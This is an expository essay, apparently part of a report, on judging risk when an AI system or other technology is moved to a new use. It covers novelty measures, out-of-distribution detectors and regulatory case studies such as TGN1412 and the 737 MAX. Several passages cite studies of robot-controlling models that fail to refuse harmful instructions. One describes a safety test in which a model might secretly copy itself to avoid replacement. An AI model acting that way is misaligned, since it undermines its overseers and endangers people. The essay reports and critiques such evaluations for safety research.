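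*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) reports similar success with a defence for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Its developers set up the defence using 55 tasks on a file system, then tested it unchanged on eight other kinds of software, including a database, a shopping site and a discussion forum. Attacks on the agents succeeded at most 6.8% of the time.

These studies may have reached different results because their systems had to do different things to be safe. Shen's model had the rules in its instructions and had to apply them to new facts. The quadcopter had to find a different safe route for each destination, and the robots had to recognise a hazard in an image and predict its consequences. If this is right, safety should carry over best where someone can state the rule in advance. But the studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation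 is only a guess.

AI abilities have carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than many people would have expected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, control simulated robots without any training for the tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, while the best of 40 publicly listed systems built for robots succeeded in 19.3%. Leet and colleagues describe another study in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups with real robot arms. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to assume that a system always does worse than a specialist at tasks outside its training.

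The results varied greatly with the model and the task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of the same simulated trials, although the use was just as new for it. Astra succeeded in 60% of trials of pushing a T-shaped block into place, where no specialised system reached 1%. But it succeeded in none of the trials of inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised system reached 59%. When Zhang and colleagues moved Astra to real robots, they stopped the tests because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. They thought it understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

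### A drop in performance and a missed risk

Most of the AI evidence concerns whether a system behaves worse in a new use, not whether the risk estimate was too low. If an assessor expects the refusal rate to fall from 73% to 19% and it does, the new use is more dangerous than chat, but her estimate was right. Sun and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the results, so their study cannot show that experts would have missed the drop.

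It does show how much an estimate depends on the test behind it. The six models on the real robot had refused 72% of requests in text. An assessor who relied on that figure would have expected them to fail to refuse 28% of the harmful instructions under gripper control, but the real figure was 82%. An assessor who relied on the simulated robot would have expected 81%. For joint control, the simulation overstated the danger, predicting 69% when the real figure was 59%. The use was equally new to both assessors, but only the one who relied on the text results would have badly underestimated the risk.

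Assessors often rely on text-based tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise safety tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. A test might state plainly that the company will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to piece that fact together from emails, lunch plans and policy documents, and it could act in many ways that the test doesn't offer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that such answers are unlikely to predict what agents do, but they call this an open empirical question. Sun and colleagues' results support this conclusion for five tasks on a robot.

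The quadcopter experiment could have misled an assessor in the same way. If she had looked only at tasks from training, she would have seen errors below 1 with every teacher and might have expected similar results elsewhere. She would have discovered her mistake by testing on a few new destinations.

AI developers could run the deciding test more easily than rocket engineers, because they can try one model in hundreds of simulated uses within days. Before each trial, assessors would write down how often they expected harmful actions, for both familiar and new uses. If the forecasts were too low only for the new uses, the developers would know roughly how much to raise the next forecast for a new use. Simulated trials would still miss harms that depend on real people over long periods, such as the clerks' loss of skill, so the developers would also need to compare forecasts with outcomes in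 uses that had been running for years.

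## Whether novelty can be defined and measured

Testing whether risk estimates are too low for new uses requires sorting uses into new and familiar. Any rule of extra caution depends on the same sorting. A novelty trigger needs a yes-or-no answer on whether a use is new, and the premium k(n) needs a value for n. If two assessors reach very different answers about the same proposal, the operator can hire the one whose answer it prefers.

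### Every use is new, or none is

Suppose the assistant's familiar use is answering letters from an insurer's customers, and the new use is deciding their claims. An assessor who describes both as "reading a customer's document and responding to it" will conclude that the assistant has done this 1,000,000 times. Another might describe the proposal as "deciding winter claims for burst pipes in rented flats, with two clerks checking" and conclude that it has never done this. Any use is new if it is described narrowly enough, and familiar if it is described broadly enough. This is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups with different track records, and nothing in the case itself shows which group to use.

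The more finely a situation is described, the fewer past cases match it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes judging machine-learning components, such as a car's pedestrian detector, separately for each driving situation. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations, and each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number. Ten such conditions would make 1,024 situations, with an average of about 980 of the assistant's million past cases in each. Twenty would make more than a million situations, with an average of about one case in each.

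A coarse description has the opposite fault, because it groups together conditions with different error rates. For example, a camera-based system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, and a single failure rate for all weather hides this. The best description would separate only the conditions that change the error rate, but for a new use, nobody yet knows all of them.

A partial remedy is to make the proposer choose a description and keep to it. *RAIL* (2026) presents an automatic method for rating how ready an AI technology is, on a scale from 1 to 9. A technology can be fully ready for one narrow task while a more general version is still basic research, so a rating means little without a stated scope. The method therefore rates a technology at the level of generality its description claims. The rating falls if the evidence covers less than that, and a rating for a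 narrow task applies only to that task. For example, an assistant described as able to do "insurance work" would get a low rating if the evidence covered only writing letters. The operator could get a higher rating by limiting the description to letters, but that rating would not cover handling insurance claims.

Two assessors also need to start from the same description of a use, because otherwise they may be grading different uses. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for writing one. A team interviews the people who will use the system or be affected by it, then records the workflow, the constraints, the likely variations in use and the main uncertainties in a short brief. In the paper's example, a rail company wants AI to rank job applicants, and the brief has to cover how the ranking might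 change the way staff talk about candidates. A shared brief isn't a measure of how new the use is.

### Grading the technology and its application separately

The simplest measure of novelty is a table of categories. The best-known one comes from DNV-RP-A203, a 2011 recommended practice by DNV (later DNV GL). The standard *Horizontal Axis Tidal Turbines* (2014), which DNV GL wrote for an Energy Technologies Institute project, builds on that practice. It grades each part of a turbine by how proven the technology is and how well the industry knows the application.

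| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Class 1 means no new technical challenges, class 2 new uncertainties, class 3 new challenges, and class 4 demanding new challenges. An application can be new because of its operating conditions, environment or purpose. Using a proven part in a new setting therefore raises it from class 1 to class 2, the same increase as if the part had only a limited field history.

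Engineers first split the system into parts. In Energy Technologies Institute slides on the standard, DNV GL divides a generic tidal turbine into 15 subsystems, and the drivetrain further into parts such as gears, bearings and shafts. Each part's class in the table then determines how much extra work its novelty triggers. From class 2 upward, engineers must record where the assumptions of existing standards do not fit the part's application. From class 3 upward, they must also study its possible failures in more detail. Under the standard, engineers should separately allow for novelty when they estimate the probability of a failure, but novel parts don't have to offer a larger benefit.

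Splitting the system is useful for the claims office too. Reading a customer's letter would be class 1, because the assistant has done it for years. Deciding whether to pay would be class 2, a proven system with a new application. Having clerks check the AI's decisions would be class 4 if no office has ever done it, and this would direct attention to the part of the system where clerks might slowly lose their skill.

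The classes are coarse, however. A chat model that starts deciding insurance claims and one that starts controlling robot arms are both in class 2, though Sun and colleagues found that models refuse dangerous requests far less often when they control a robot. The classes also deliberately exclude the consequences of failure. According to the standard, a class 4 part may have little effect on the whole system when it fails. The standard suggests combining the class with the consequences of failure to decide which parts to examine first.

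Organisations also define new technology differently. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), for a planned NASA telescope, treats a technology as new if its application is new or demands more than the technology has shown in performance, form or integration with other parts. The plan states that there is no sharp boundary between new technology and ordinary engineering, and that classifying a technology always takes some judgement. ABS's *New Technology Qualification Cutsheet*, from an American body that certifies ships, treats designs and procedures as new if they have no service experience or no rules that directly apply. It has four categories of novelty, the first of which covers existing designs that challenge present limits.

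DNV's practice has moved away from the word "new". According to its document history, its title was "Qualification of New Technology" in 2011 and 2012 and became "Technology Qualification" in 2013. The 2019 edition is for technologies that existing, validated requirements do not cover. Engineers can more easily check whether a requirement covers a part than agree on whether the part is new.

A table can also leave out novelty. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, analysed 774 AI cases and produced seven grids for spotting harmful projects before development begins. They focus mainly on the gap between the performance a task needs and what a model can realistically reach. Such a gap would count against a demanding use even if companies had been attempting it for years.

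### Similarity to past cases

Instead of a yes or no, an assessor can give each past case a weight for how closely it resembles the present one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, built a theory of choice on such weights. A person remembers cases, each made up of a problem q, an act a and a result r. Facing a new problem p, she scores each act by how well it turned out before:

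U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which she chose act a. The function s(p, q) is the similarity between the old problem and the new one, and u(r) is how good the result was. The theory doesn't require probabilities or a list of possible outcomes, as Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) pointed out in a working paper with the same title. A harm nobody foresaw starts to count once it has happened in a similar case.

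In this version an act with no history scores zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, call that "not very plausible", because someone considering a new house in a street where she once lived will draw on that experience. They therefore let similarity apply to a problem and an act together:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r)

The sum now covers every case she remembers, including those in which she chose a different act b. Driving on the left in New York may then resemble driving on the right in London, though the cities and the acts both differ.

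The old record is worth $10 million to the operator, which is $20 million of benefit from a million letters minus $10 million for ten harmful errors. If each letter counts as a hundredth of a claim, the letters add $100,000 to the score for deciding claims, and the 2,000 clean trial cases add $40,000. The new use therefore scores $140,000, while the familiar one scores about $10 million. But the weighted average per case is higher for the new use, at $11.67 against $10. The familiar use scores higher only because the formula adds results instead of averaging them, which favors a longer record even when the average gain is smaller.

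That resembles a novelty premium, but its size depends on how content the person is with familiar options and has little to do with risk. Zero on the utility scale is her aspiration level, the result that would leave her neither pleased nor disappointed. If the operator had hoped for $12 a case, the familiar use would score about −$2 million, and the operator would prefer something unlike anything it had done before, which would score zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) explain in *Case-Based Optimization* that if some act already reaches the aspiration level, the person chooses among such acts and doesn't experiment with others.

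The similarity figure comes from the person making the decision. The 1997 paper shows how to infer it from her preferences. An assessor asks which act she would choose if the past cases had turned out differently, then infers the weights from her answers. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) infer the utilities in the same way. The resulting weights are consistent with that person's choices, but two people could each be consistent while one counts a letter as a tenth of a claim and the other as a thousandth. The method therefore shows that assessors disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

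The weights are still useful outside the theory. Counting each letter as a hundredth of a claim turns 10 errors in 1,000,000 cases into 0.1 errors in 10,000. These are the parameters of the Gamma(0.1, 10,000) distribution used earlier for the operator's beliefs about the new use.

### Overlap between old and new cases

Similarity weights can come from data if the operator knows what kinds of case each use involves. In importance weighting, a statistician reweights old cases so that their mix matches the new use. The weight of each case is

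w = (share of its type in the new use) / (share of its type in the old use)

The estimated error rate for the new use is then the weighted average over the old cases. A few heavily weighted cases carry less information than many equally weighted ones, so statisticians also calculate an effective sample size:

effective cases = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

A new use might consist entirely of case types that made up 0.1% of the old one, perhaps letters in which a customer asked whether the insurer would pay. If the old record holds 1,000,000 letters, 1,000 of them are of these types. Each of those gets a weight of 1/0.001, or 1,000, and every other letter gets zero. The weights add up to 1,000,000 and their squares to 1,000,000,000. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives an effective number of 1,000 cases. If the old record had no letters of these types, no old case would get any weight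 and the effective number would be zero. If half of the new cases were ordinary letters and half were of the rare types, the effective number would be about 4,000.

Even if an operator has a million past cases, the thousand that are relevant to the new use are too few to estimate an error rate near 1 in 100,000 with any precision. If none of the thousand ended in a harmful error, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 300 per 100,000, which is 150 times the break-even rate. If one of the ten past errors happened among them, the estimate would rise to 100 per 100,000.

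Herd and colleagues also keep a separate count for each situation. For an outcome that is either safe or unsafe, their measure of uncertainty is usually 2 / (cases + 2). It falls from 100% with no cases to 67% with one and 0.2% with a thousand. An engineer can use this measure to see which situations lack data, but not to tell whether there are enough data. At 0.2% uncertainty, for example, the same bound of 300 per 100,000 still applies.

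Overlap is the most informative of the measures so far, but it has two weaknesses. The first is again the reference class problem, because the result depends on which letters the operator counts as similar. Matching claims to all letters that mentioned a claim might give a share of 5% and 50,000 relevant cases, while matching them only to letters about burst pipes might give 0.001% and 10 cases.

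The second is that the calculation leaves out any type of case that is not in the old record. Suppose 99% of the new cases match old ones and 1% are of a type not in the old record. The formula still gives close to a million effective cases, because it only weights the old cases. But the unmatched 1% is 1,000 cases a year. If the assistant made harmful errors in 1 in 1,000 of them, it would make one extra harmful error a year, which would cancel the expected gain. The operator should therefore report the share of new cases with no match alongside the effective number.

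### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Images and free-form letters vary in too many ways for people to sort them by hand, so machine-learning researchers have built detectors that flag out-of-distribution inputs automatically. Some detectors flag inputs for which the model has low confidence, often measured by the probability it gives its top answer. Others use the model's internal representation of each input, a long list of numbers called features, and flag inputs whose features are far from those of the training data.

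Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity is the same as novelty. A model may be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous input and sure about something it has never seen. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs can confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has whatever feature the model uses to separate them.

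Measuring novelty by distance in features fails for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a model on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A standard detector of new images scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detectors improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when the researchers kept only the features most useful for spotting a particular kind of new image. But choosing those features requires already having the new images, and features that helped with one kind often hurt with another.

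Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detectors can do worse on stranger inputs, which one might expect them to catch most easily. They tested 40 detectors, mostly on a model that classifies skin lesions, using photographs with ink marks or colour charts that were absent from the training images. Most detectors did better when the mark was reddish, like the lesions, than when it was black, green or purple. One widely used detector scored 31.5% higher on red ink than on black.

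To check the cause, the researchers trained some models on chest X-rays in which the heart was bright, as usual, and others on X-rays in which it was artificially darkened. Detectors were better at finding bright patches with the first models and dark patches with the second. What a detector finds therefore seems to depend on which features the model has learned to respond to. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit.

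For deciding how much caution a use needs, it matters more whether the flagged inputs are the ones the model gets wrong. In the ink tests, detection correlated only weakly with lost accuracy (0.39). Purple ink cut the model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, yet it was among the colours that were harder to detect. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly argues that, in systems that locate objects in a scene, recent detectors flag unfamiliar things rather than dangerous failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

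Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that detectors based on features predict an image classifier's mistakes worse than the classifier's own confidence does. But confidence doesn't register every change in the features. In one model, each image has 768 features, and small changes to the image can alter them in 767 independent directions without affecting confidence. Shin and Kim therefore combined confidence with a measure of how unusual an image is for its assigned class. The combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions, with larger gains on natural changes than on artificial distortions. Comparing the image with the whole training set instead worked less well and was misleading under some natural changes.

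All of these detectors look at inputs, but much of what is new about a use lies elsewhere. Researchers usually distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answers to them do not, from semantic shift, in which new kinds of things appear. A billing assistant moved from a shop to a hospital may encounter neither, though its use there is new. A detector can still help after deployment by sending unusual claims to a clerk, but the insurer can't use it to measure how new the use is. Anthony and colleagues note that nobody can set an absolute limit for "out-of-distribution" in advance, because doing so would require a perfect detector.

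### Carrying a safety record into new conditions

The next method estimates how much of the old safety record still counts in a new setting, rather than how new the setting is. Confidence bootstrapping, which extends a safety claim as a clean record grows, assumes that conditions stay the same. When they change, engineers often either keep the whole record or throw it all away. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao look for a way to keep part of it. Their example is a driverless car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive through spring and summer in the same city.

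Let X_A be the unknown chance of failure per driving scenario in the old season, and X_B the chance in the new one. An assessor does not have to describe her beliefs about them fully. She commits to three statements, which in the worked example are:

Pr(X_A ≤ 1 in 10,000) = 0.8

Pr(X_B ≤ 1 in 10,000) = 0.8

Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = 0.9

The last one means she is 90% sure the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. She might support it with weather and traffic data. In the example, hazardous scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

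Many different sets of beliefs fit these statements. For each set, the method updates on the scenarios driven without failure, n_A in the old season and n_B in the new. It does this by multiplying the weight on each pair of failure rates by

(1 − x_A)^n_A × (1 − x_B)^n_B

For each set of beliefs, it then calculates the probability that X_B meets the target of at most 1 in 1,000, and it reports the lowest of these probabilities as the confidence. The assessor can claim at least that much confidence, whichever of those sets of beliefs she holds.

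A clean winter makes a high failure rate in winter less likely and, because she is fairly sure that summer is no worse, in summer too. After 500 clean winter scenarios and no summer driving, her confidence in the target has risen above the 80% she started with. In the example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

That exchange rate holds only for these figures, and additional winter driving adds less and less evidence. She still thinks there is a 10% chance that summer is the more dangerous season, and a winter without accidents does little to lower it. Only summer driving, or better reasons to think the seasons are alike, can lower it much.

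The method also needs a reason to believe that the new setting is no worse, and the claims office has none. A mistake in a letter may only confuse a customer, while a mistake in a claim can cost her the money to repair her home, so harmful errors could well be more common in claims. The method assumes a clean record too, but the assistant has made ten harmful errors. The method would better suit a smaller change, such as extending a clean record on burst-pipe claims to broken-window claims, if the insurer had grounds to think the window claims simpler.

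### The measures side by side

Applied to the same proposal, deciding claims instead of answering letters, the measures give answers of different kinds.

| Measure | What the assessor needs | Answer for the new use | Where assessors can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV's table | The system's history and a description of the use | Class 2, with class 4 for the clerks' checking | Whether the application counts as known |
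| Case-based similarity | A weight for each past case | 10,000 cases' worth of evidence, at a weight of 0.01 | The weight |
| Overlap | The mix of case types in both uses | 1,000 relevant cases, if the matching types were 0.1% of the old ones | How finely to sort the cases |
| Detector | The model and a sample of claims | The share of claims that look unusual | Which detector, and where to set its threshold |
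| Evidence reuse | Reasons to think the new use is no worse | No answer, because the operator lacks such reasons | How sure to be that it is no worse |

The operator can fill in DNV's table in an afternoon, before it has any data, so the table is suitable for a trigger, which only determines whether to look harder. It is a poor basis for a premium, because a difference of one class can't justify a difference of $500,000. Overlap is a number the operator could use in a calculation, and another assessor with the same records and case types would get the same result.

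None of this shows that assessors would agree in practice. An organisation could check by giving several assessors, working independently, the same fifty proposals with the same written brief for each. If the assessors usually agreed on the class but their estimates of the amount of relevant evidence differed by a factor of a hundred, the organisation could use the class for a trigger but should not base a premium on the evidence estimate. The assessors should have nothing to gain from the answer, since a firm that would face extra review for a new use has an incentive to prefer the coarse description.

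### Whether relevant evidence leaves novelty any work

If the operator can measure how much of its evidence is relevant, it may not need to ask how new the use is. Each row of the next table discounts the old record of 10 errors in 1,000,000 cases by a different amount. The average error rate stays at 1 in 100,000 in every row, but the operator becomes less certain of it as the discount grows.

| Each old case counts as | Equivalent record | Standard deviation of the rate, per 100,000 | Estimate after a harmful error in the first case, per 100,000 | What a first stage of 10,000 cases adds |
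|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 10 errors in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Almost nothing |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | $6,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 11 | $360,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 in 1,000 | 10 | 101 | $780,000 |

The discount alone determines how fast the operator should change its mind and how much it gains by starting small. A person who dislikes unknown odds can also use the discount, because her premium depends on the spread of the rate. For her, n in k(n) would measure missing evidence rather than newness. A new use backed by an enormous trial would then carry almost no premium, while an old use would start to carry one if its conditions changed, because part of its record would no longer count. NASA's change to the shuttle's foam, for example, would raise n even though the use would still be labeled "familiar".

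Engineers already adjust some safety margins for how much is known. In DNV GL's slides on tidal turbines, the designer multiplies the forces expected from waves and currents by a factor that depends on how well the site has been measured. The factor is 1.00 with several years of data, 1.05 with one month of measurements and 1.25 with incomplete ones. It is the same for novel and conventional turbines, so a novel turbine at a well-measured site gets no increase from it.

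The risk estimate should account for whether the new use is more dangerous on average. That information has to come from the reference class, through shrinkage or a similar correction, since the discount does not provide it.

Counts of cases also miss slow harms such as the clerks' loss of skill. Checking for those harms means asking whether any office has worked this way for years, which is a question about newness. But the operator could record the years of relevant experience alongside the count. This would also make it clear when a familiar use had grown from nothing to a million cases in a few months.

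Shin and Kim's experiments suggest how to test whether newness predicts harm beyond both numbers. Comparing each image with its assigned class instead of the whole training set improved their detector by 5.6 percentage points when it worked alone. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the detector with the model's confidence, because confidence already carried most of the same information. A novelty score could likewise predict harm well on its own but add little once both numbers are known. The test described earlier, which compares new and familiar uses with the same estimated risk, would therefore also have to match them on relevant evidence and years of experience.

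## What extra steps for new uses have caught, missed and cost

Several American and European rules already require extra steps when a feature or use is new. Without a good measure of novelty, each rule has to define "new" in words. The record of these rules is the most direct evidence of how such requirements work in practice, though it consists mostly of single cases.

### What the rules count as new

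| Rule | What counts as new | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft certification | A "novel or unusual design feature" that existing safety standards do not adequately cover | The regulator writes extra standards for that design |
| US chemicals law | A use that the Environmental Protection Agency has listed as a significant new use | The company must notify the agency at least 90 days before starting |
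| US medical devices | An intended use that the similar device already on the market does not have | The maker loses the quicker route to market |
| EU data protection guidance | An innovative use of technology, usually with at least one of eight other warning signs | The organisation must assess the effect on people before it starts |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A model that its developer can't show to be about as safe as one already assessed | The developer must carry out the full set of evaluations |

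All five are triggers, and none sets a novelty premium.

The aviation rule, *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, applies only if a novel feature leaves the existing standards inadequate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issues "special conditions", which the manufacturer must meet as well as the ordinary requirements. These conditions are meant to provide the same level of safety as the existing standards, so a novel aircraft doesn't have to be safer than a conventional one.

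Boeing's 787 shows that extra steps for a new use can identify the right danger and still fail to prevent it. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, which could overheat in ways that older batteries did not. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours in service. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about 1 in 74,000. Regulators grounded the fleet for more than three months. American investigators found that Boeing had wrongly assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. The check that the special conditions led to relied on a risk estimate, which was as vulnerable to a wrong assumption as any other.

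Whether the medical-device rule treats a use as new depends largely on how broadly someone describes it. A maker can usually get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which requires the same intended use. In 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina as equivalent to earlier surgical mesh, because both reinforced weak tissue. The agency took 14 years to move the product into its high-risk class. The rule also covers only the uses a maker promotes, so surgeons could use robots for mastectomy without anyone applying for permission.

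The chemicals rule avoids some arguments about descriptions because the agency lists the new uses in advance, though it can list only uses it has thought of. The list can include uses that have lapsed. In 2019, for example, the agency required companies to notify it before resuming certain discontinued uses of asbestos.

European data protection authorities justified their criterion in guidelines known as WP248, revised in October 2017, on the grounds that the personal and social consequences of a new technology may be unknown. A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, later put an existing technology to a new use when it recorded the attendance of 22 pupils by facial recognition for three weeks. In 2019 the Swedish authority fined the school's board 200,000 kronor (about $20,000), partly because the board had not assessed the risks adequately or consulted the authority first. In most cases, however,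 an organisation writes the assessment itself and sends it to the authority only if a high risk remains, so outsiders rarely learn what these assessments have caught.

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, lets a developer do less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk, including a difference in the tools the model can use. That last condition matters for new uses, as Sun and colleagues' robot experiments showed. But the code is aimed at large-scale harms and would not apply to an ordinary change of use in a claims office. The European Commission could enforce the underlying duties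 only from August 2026, so the provision has almost no record yet.

### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of the antibody TGN1412 at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. The German company TeGenero had designed it to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, in an unusual way. Six men received the drug and two a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a severe immune reaction, and several of their organs then began to fail. They all survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

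The dose had looked very safe by the usual method. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Adjusting for body size gave a human equivalent of about 16, and dividing by the usual safety factor of ten gave 1.6. TeGenero chose 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 16 times lower than that. The British regulator reviewed and approved the trial.

The calculation assumed that monkeys would react to the drug much as people do. Researchers later found that the T cells that cause the reaction in people carry the molecule TGN1412 attaches to, while the same type of cell in the monkeys does not. The safety factor allowed for people being somewhat more sensitive than monkeys, but not for a reaction that monkeys could not have. An expert group appointed by the British government calculated that even the low dose would have occupied about 90% of the drug's targets in the body.

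The group proposed a better way to estimate a safe dose. Researchers testing a drug of this kind would estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people and start there, instead of starting from the largest dose that did animals no visible harm. The group also proposed giving the drug to one person and waiting, a precaution that would work even if the estimate was wrong. The London unit had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so the last had received the drug by the time the first was becoming ill. Waiting two hours after the first man would probably have spared the other five.

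The European Medicines Agency included both ideas in its 2007 guidelines for first-in-human trials. Under the guidelines, companies should consider how much is known about a drug's mechanism and target, and whether the animal tests are relevant to people. The agency treats a lack of such knowledge as a source of risk in itself. In 2017 it revised the guidelines to make it normal practice to dose one person first in every new group of volunteers, whether or not the drug seems especially dangerous.

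Later trials suggest the lower starting dose works. A Russian company renamed the antibody TAB08 and tested it again, starting at a thousandth of the London dose and gradually rising to about 7% of it. No volunteer had a dangerous reaction.

Dosing one person first catches only reactions that are fast and common. If a drug harmed one person in ten, the first volunteer would be unhurt 90% of the time. In January 2016 a trial in Rennes, France, gave six men daily doses of a drug called BIA 10-2474. Eighty-four volunteers had already taken it without serious harm, mostly in lower total amounts. On the fifth day one man fell ill and went to hospital, and he later died. Four of the others suffered neurological harm. Waiting a day after the first dose would not have revealed the danger, because the harm came from repeated doses. The organisers gave the remaining men another dose the morning after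 the first man went to hospital. A rule that one unexplained illness halts the trial would have prevented that dose, even without a better estimate of the drug's risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. After a sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020), *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

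Boeing's MCAS was largely a new use of old equipment. Aircraft had long used the stabiliser for trim, which relieves the pilot of steady pressure on the controls. MCAS used it to change how the control column felt in the pilot's hands. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the regulations had never accounted for this use. The panel thought the FAA would probably have required a separate analysis if FAA specialists had known the details. An earlier MCAS on a Boeing military tanker compared two sensors, but the airliner's version relied on one.

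Boeing had avoided presenting MCAS as new. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*, an internal record from 2013 contained a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Staff instead described it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. AirInsight quotes congressional investigators as finding that one of Boeing's authorised representatives agreed to this. The representative, a company employee who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf, was supposed to help ensure that new functions received extra scrutiny, but instead helped Boeing avoid it.

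Boeing had a financial reason to avoid the "new function" label. If the FAA had required pilots to train in a simulator, Boeing would have owed up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, according to CBS News. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. On these two figures alone, avoiding the label would have saved Boeing money on average if it raised the chance of such a crisis by less than about 2 percentage points. That calculation leaves out the passengers, who gained almost nothing from the saving and bore most of the danger.

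The investigators also found that Boeing had evidence against its risk estimate, which assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. AirInsight reports that the investigators found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of this told the FAA. Boeing did not change the design or the training in response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS from rare high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, but key FAA specialists did not learn of the change.

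A novelty premium would have helped little, because Boeing would have added it to an estimate that left out its own test result. Outside engineers might have found that result in a review, but Boeing controlled the description that would have triggered one. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that even after the crashes, the FAA and Boeing both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. In late 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the pilot. This requirement is harder to evade than one based on newness, because it depends on what the system does, whatever the company calls it.

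After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Driverless cars in new cities and conditions

Driverless-car companies usually begin with a few cars in one district and expand as results come in. California's Department of Motor Vehicles permits driverless cars only under stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. A company must apply again to add a city or drive in other conditions. Texas did not yet require a state permit when Waymo opened its service in Austin in March 2025.

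A small first stage worked well for Zoox, which Amazon owns. In April 2025 one of its empty cars collided with another car in Las Vegas because it had wrongly predicted what the other driver would do. Zoox paused driverless operations, corrected the software in all 270 of its vehicles and did not open the service to the public until that September.

Waymo's record in Austin is harder to interpret. In the autumn of 2025, the city's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, including at least five times after the company had updated its software to prevent it. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the fault. Nobody was hurt. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, so the move there may not have created the fault but revealed one that had gone unrecorded for years in cities whose buses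 have no cameras.

Waymo also had trouble in cities it knew well. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company had programmed them to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Waymo said its cars had passed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, so a single car could usually manage the task. A trial with a few cars would have shown only that, and missed the backlog that formed when hundreds of cars sent requests together. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, on streets where the company had driven for years.

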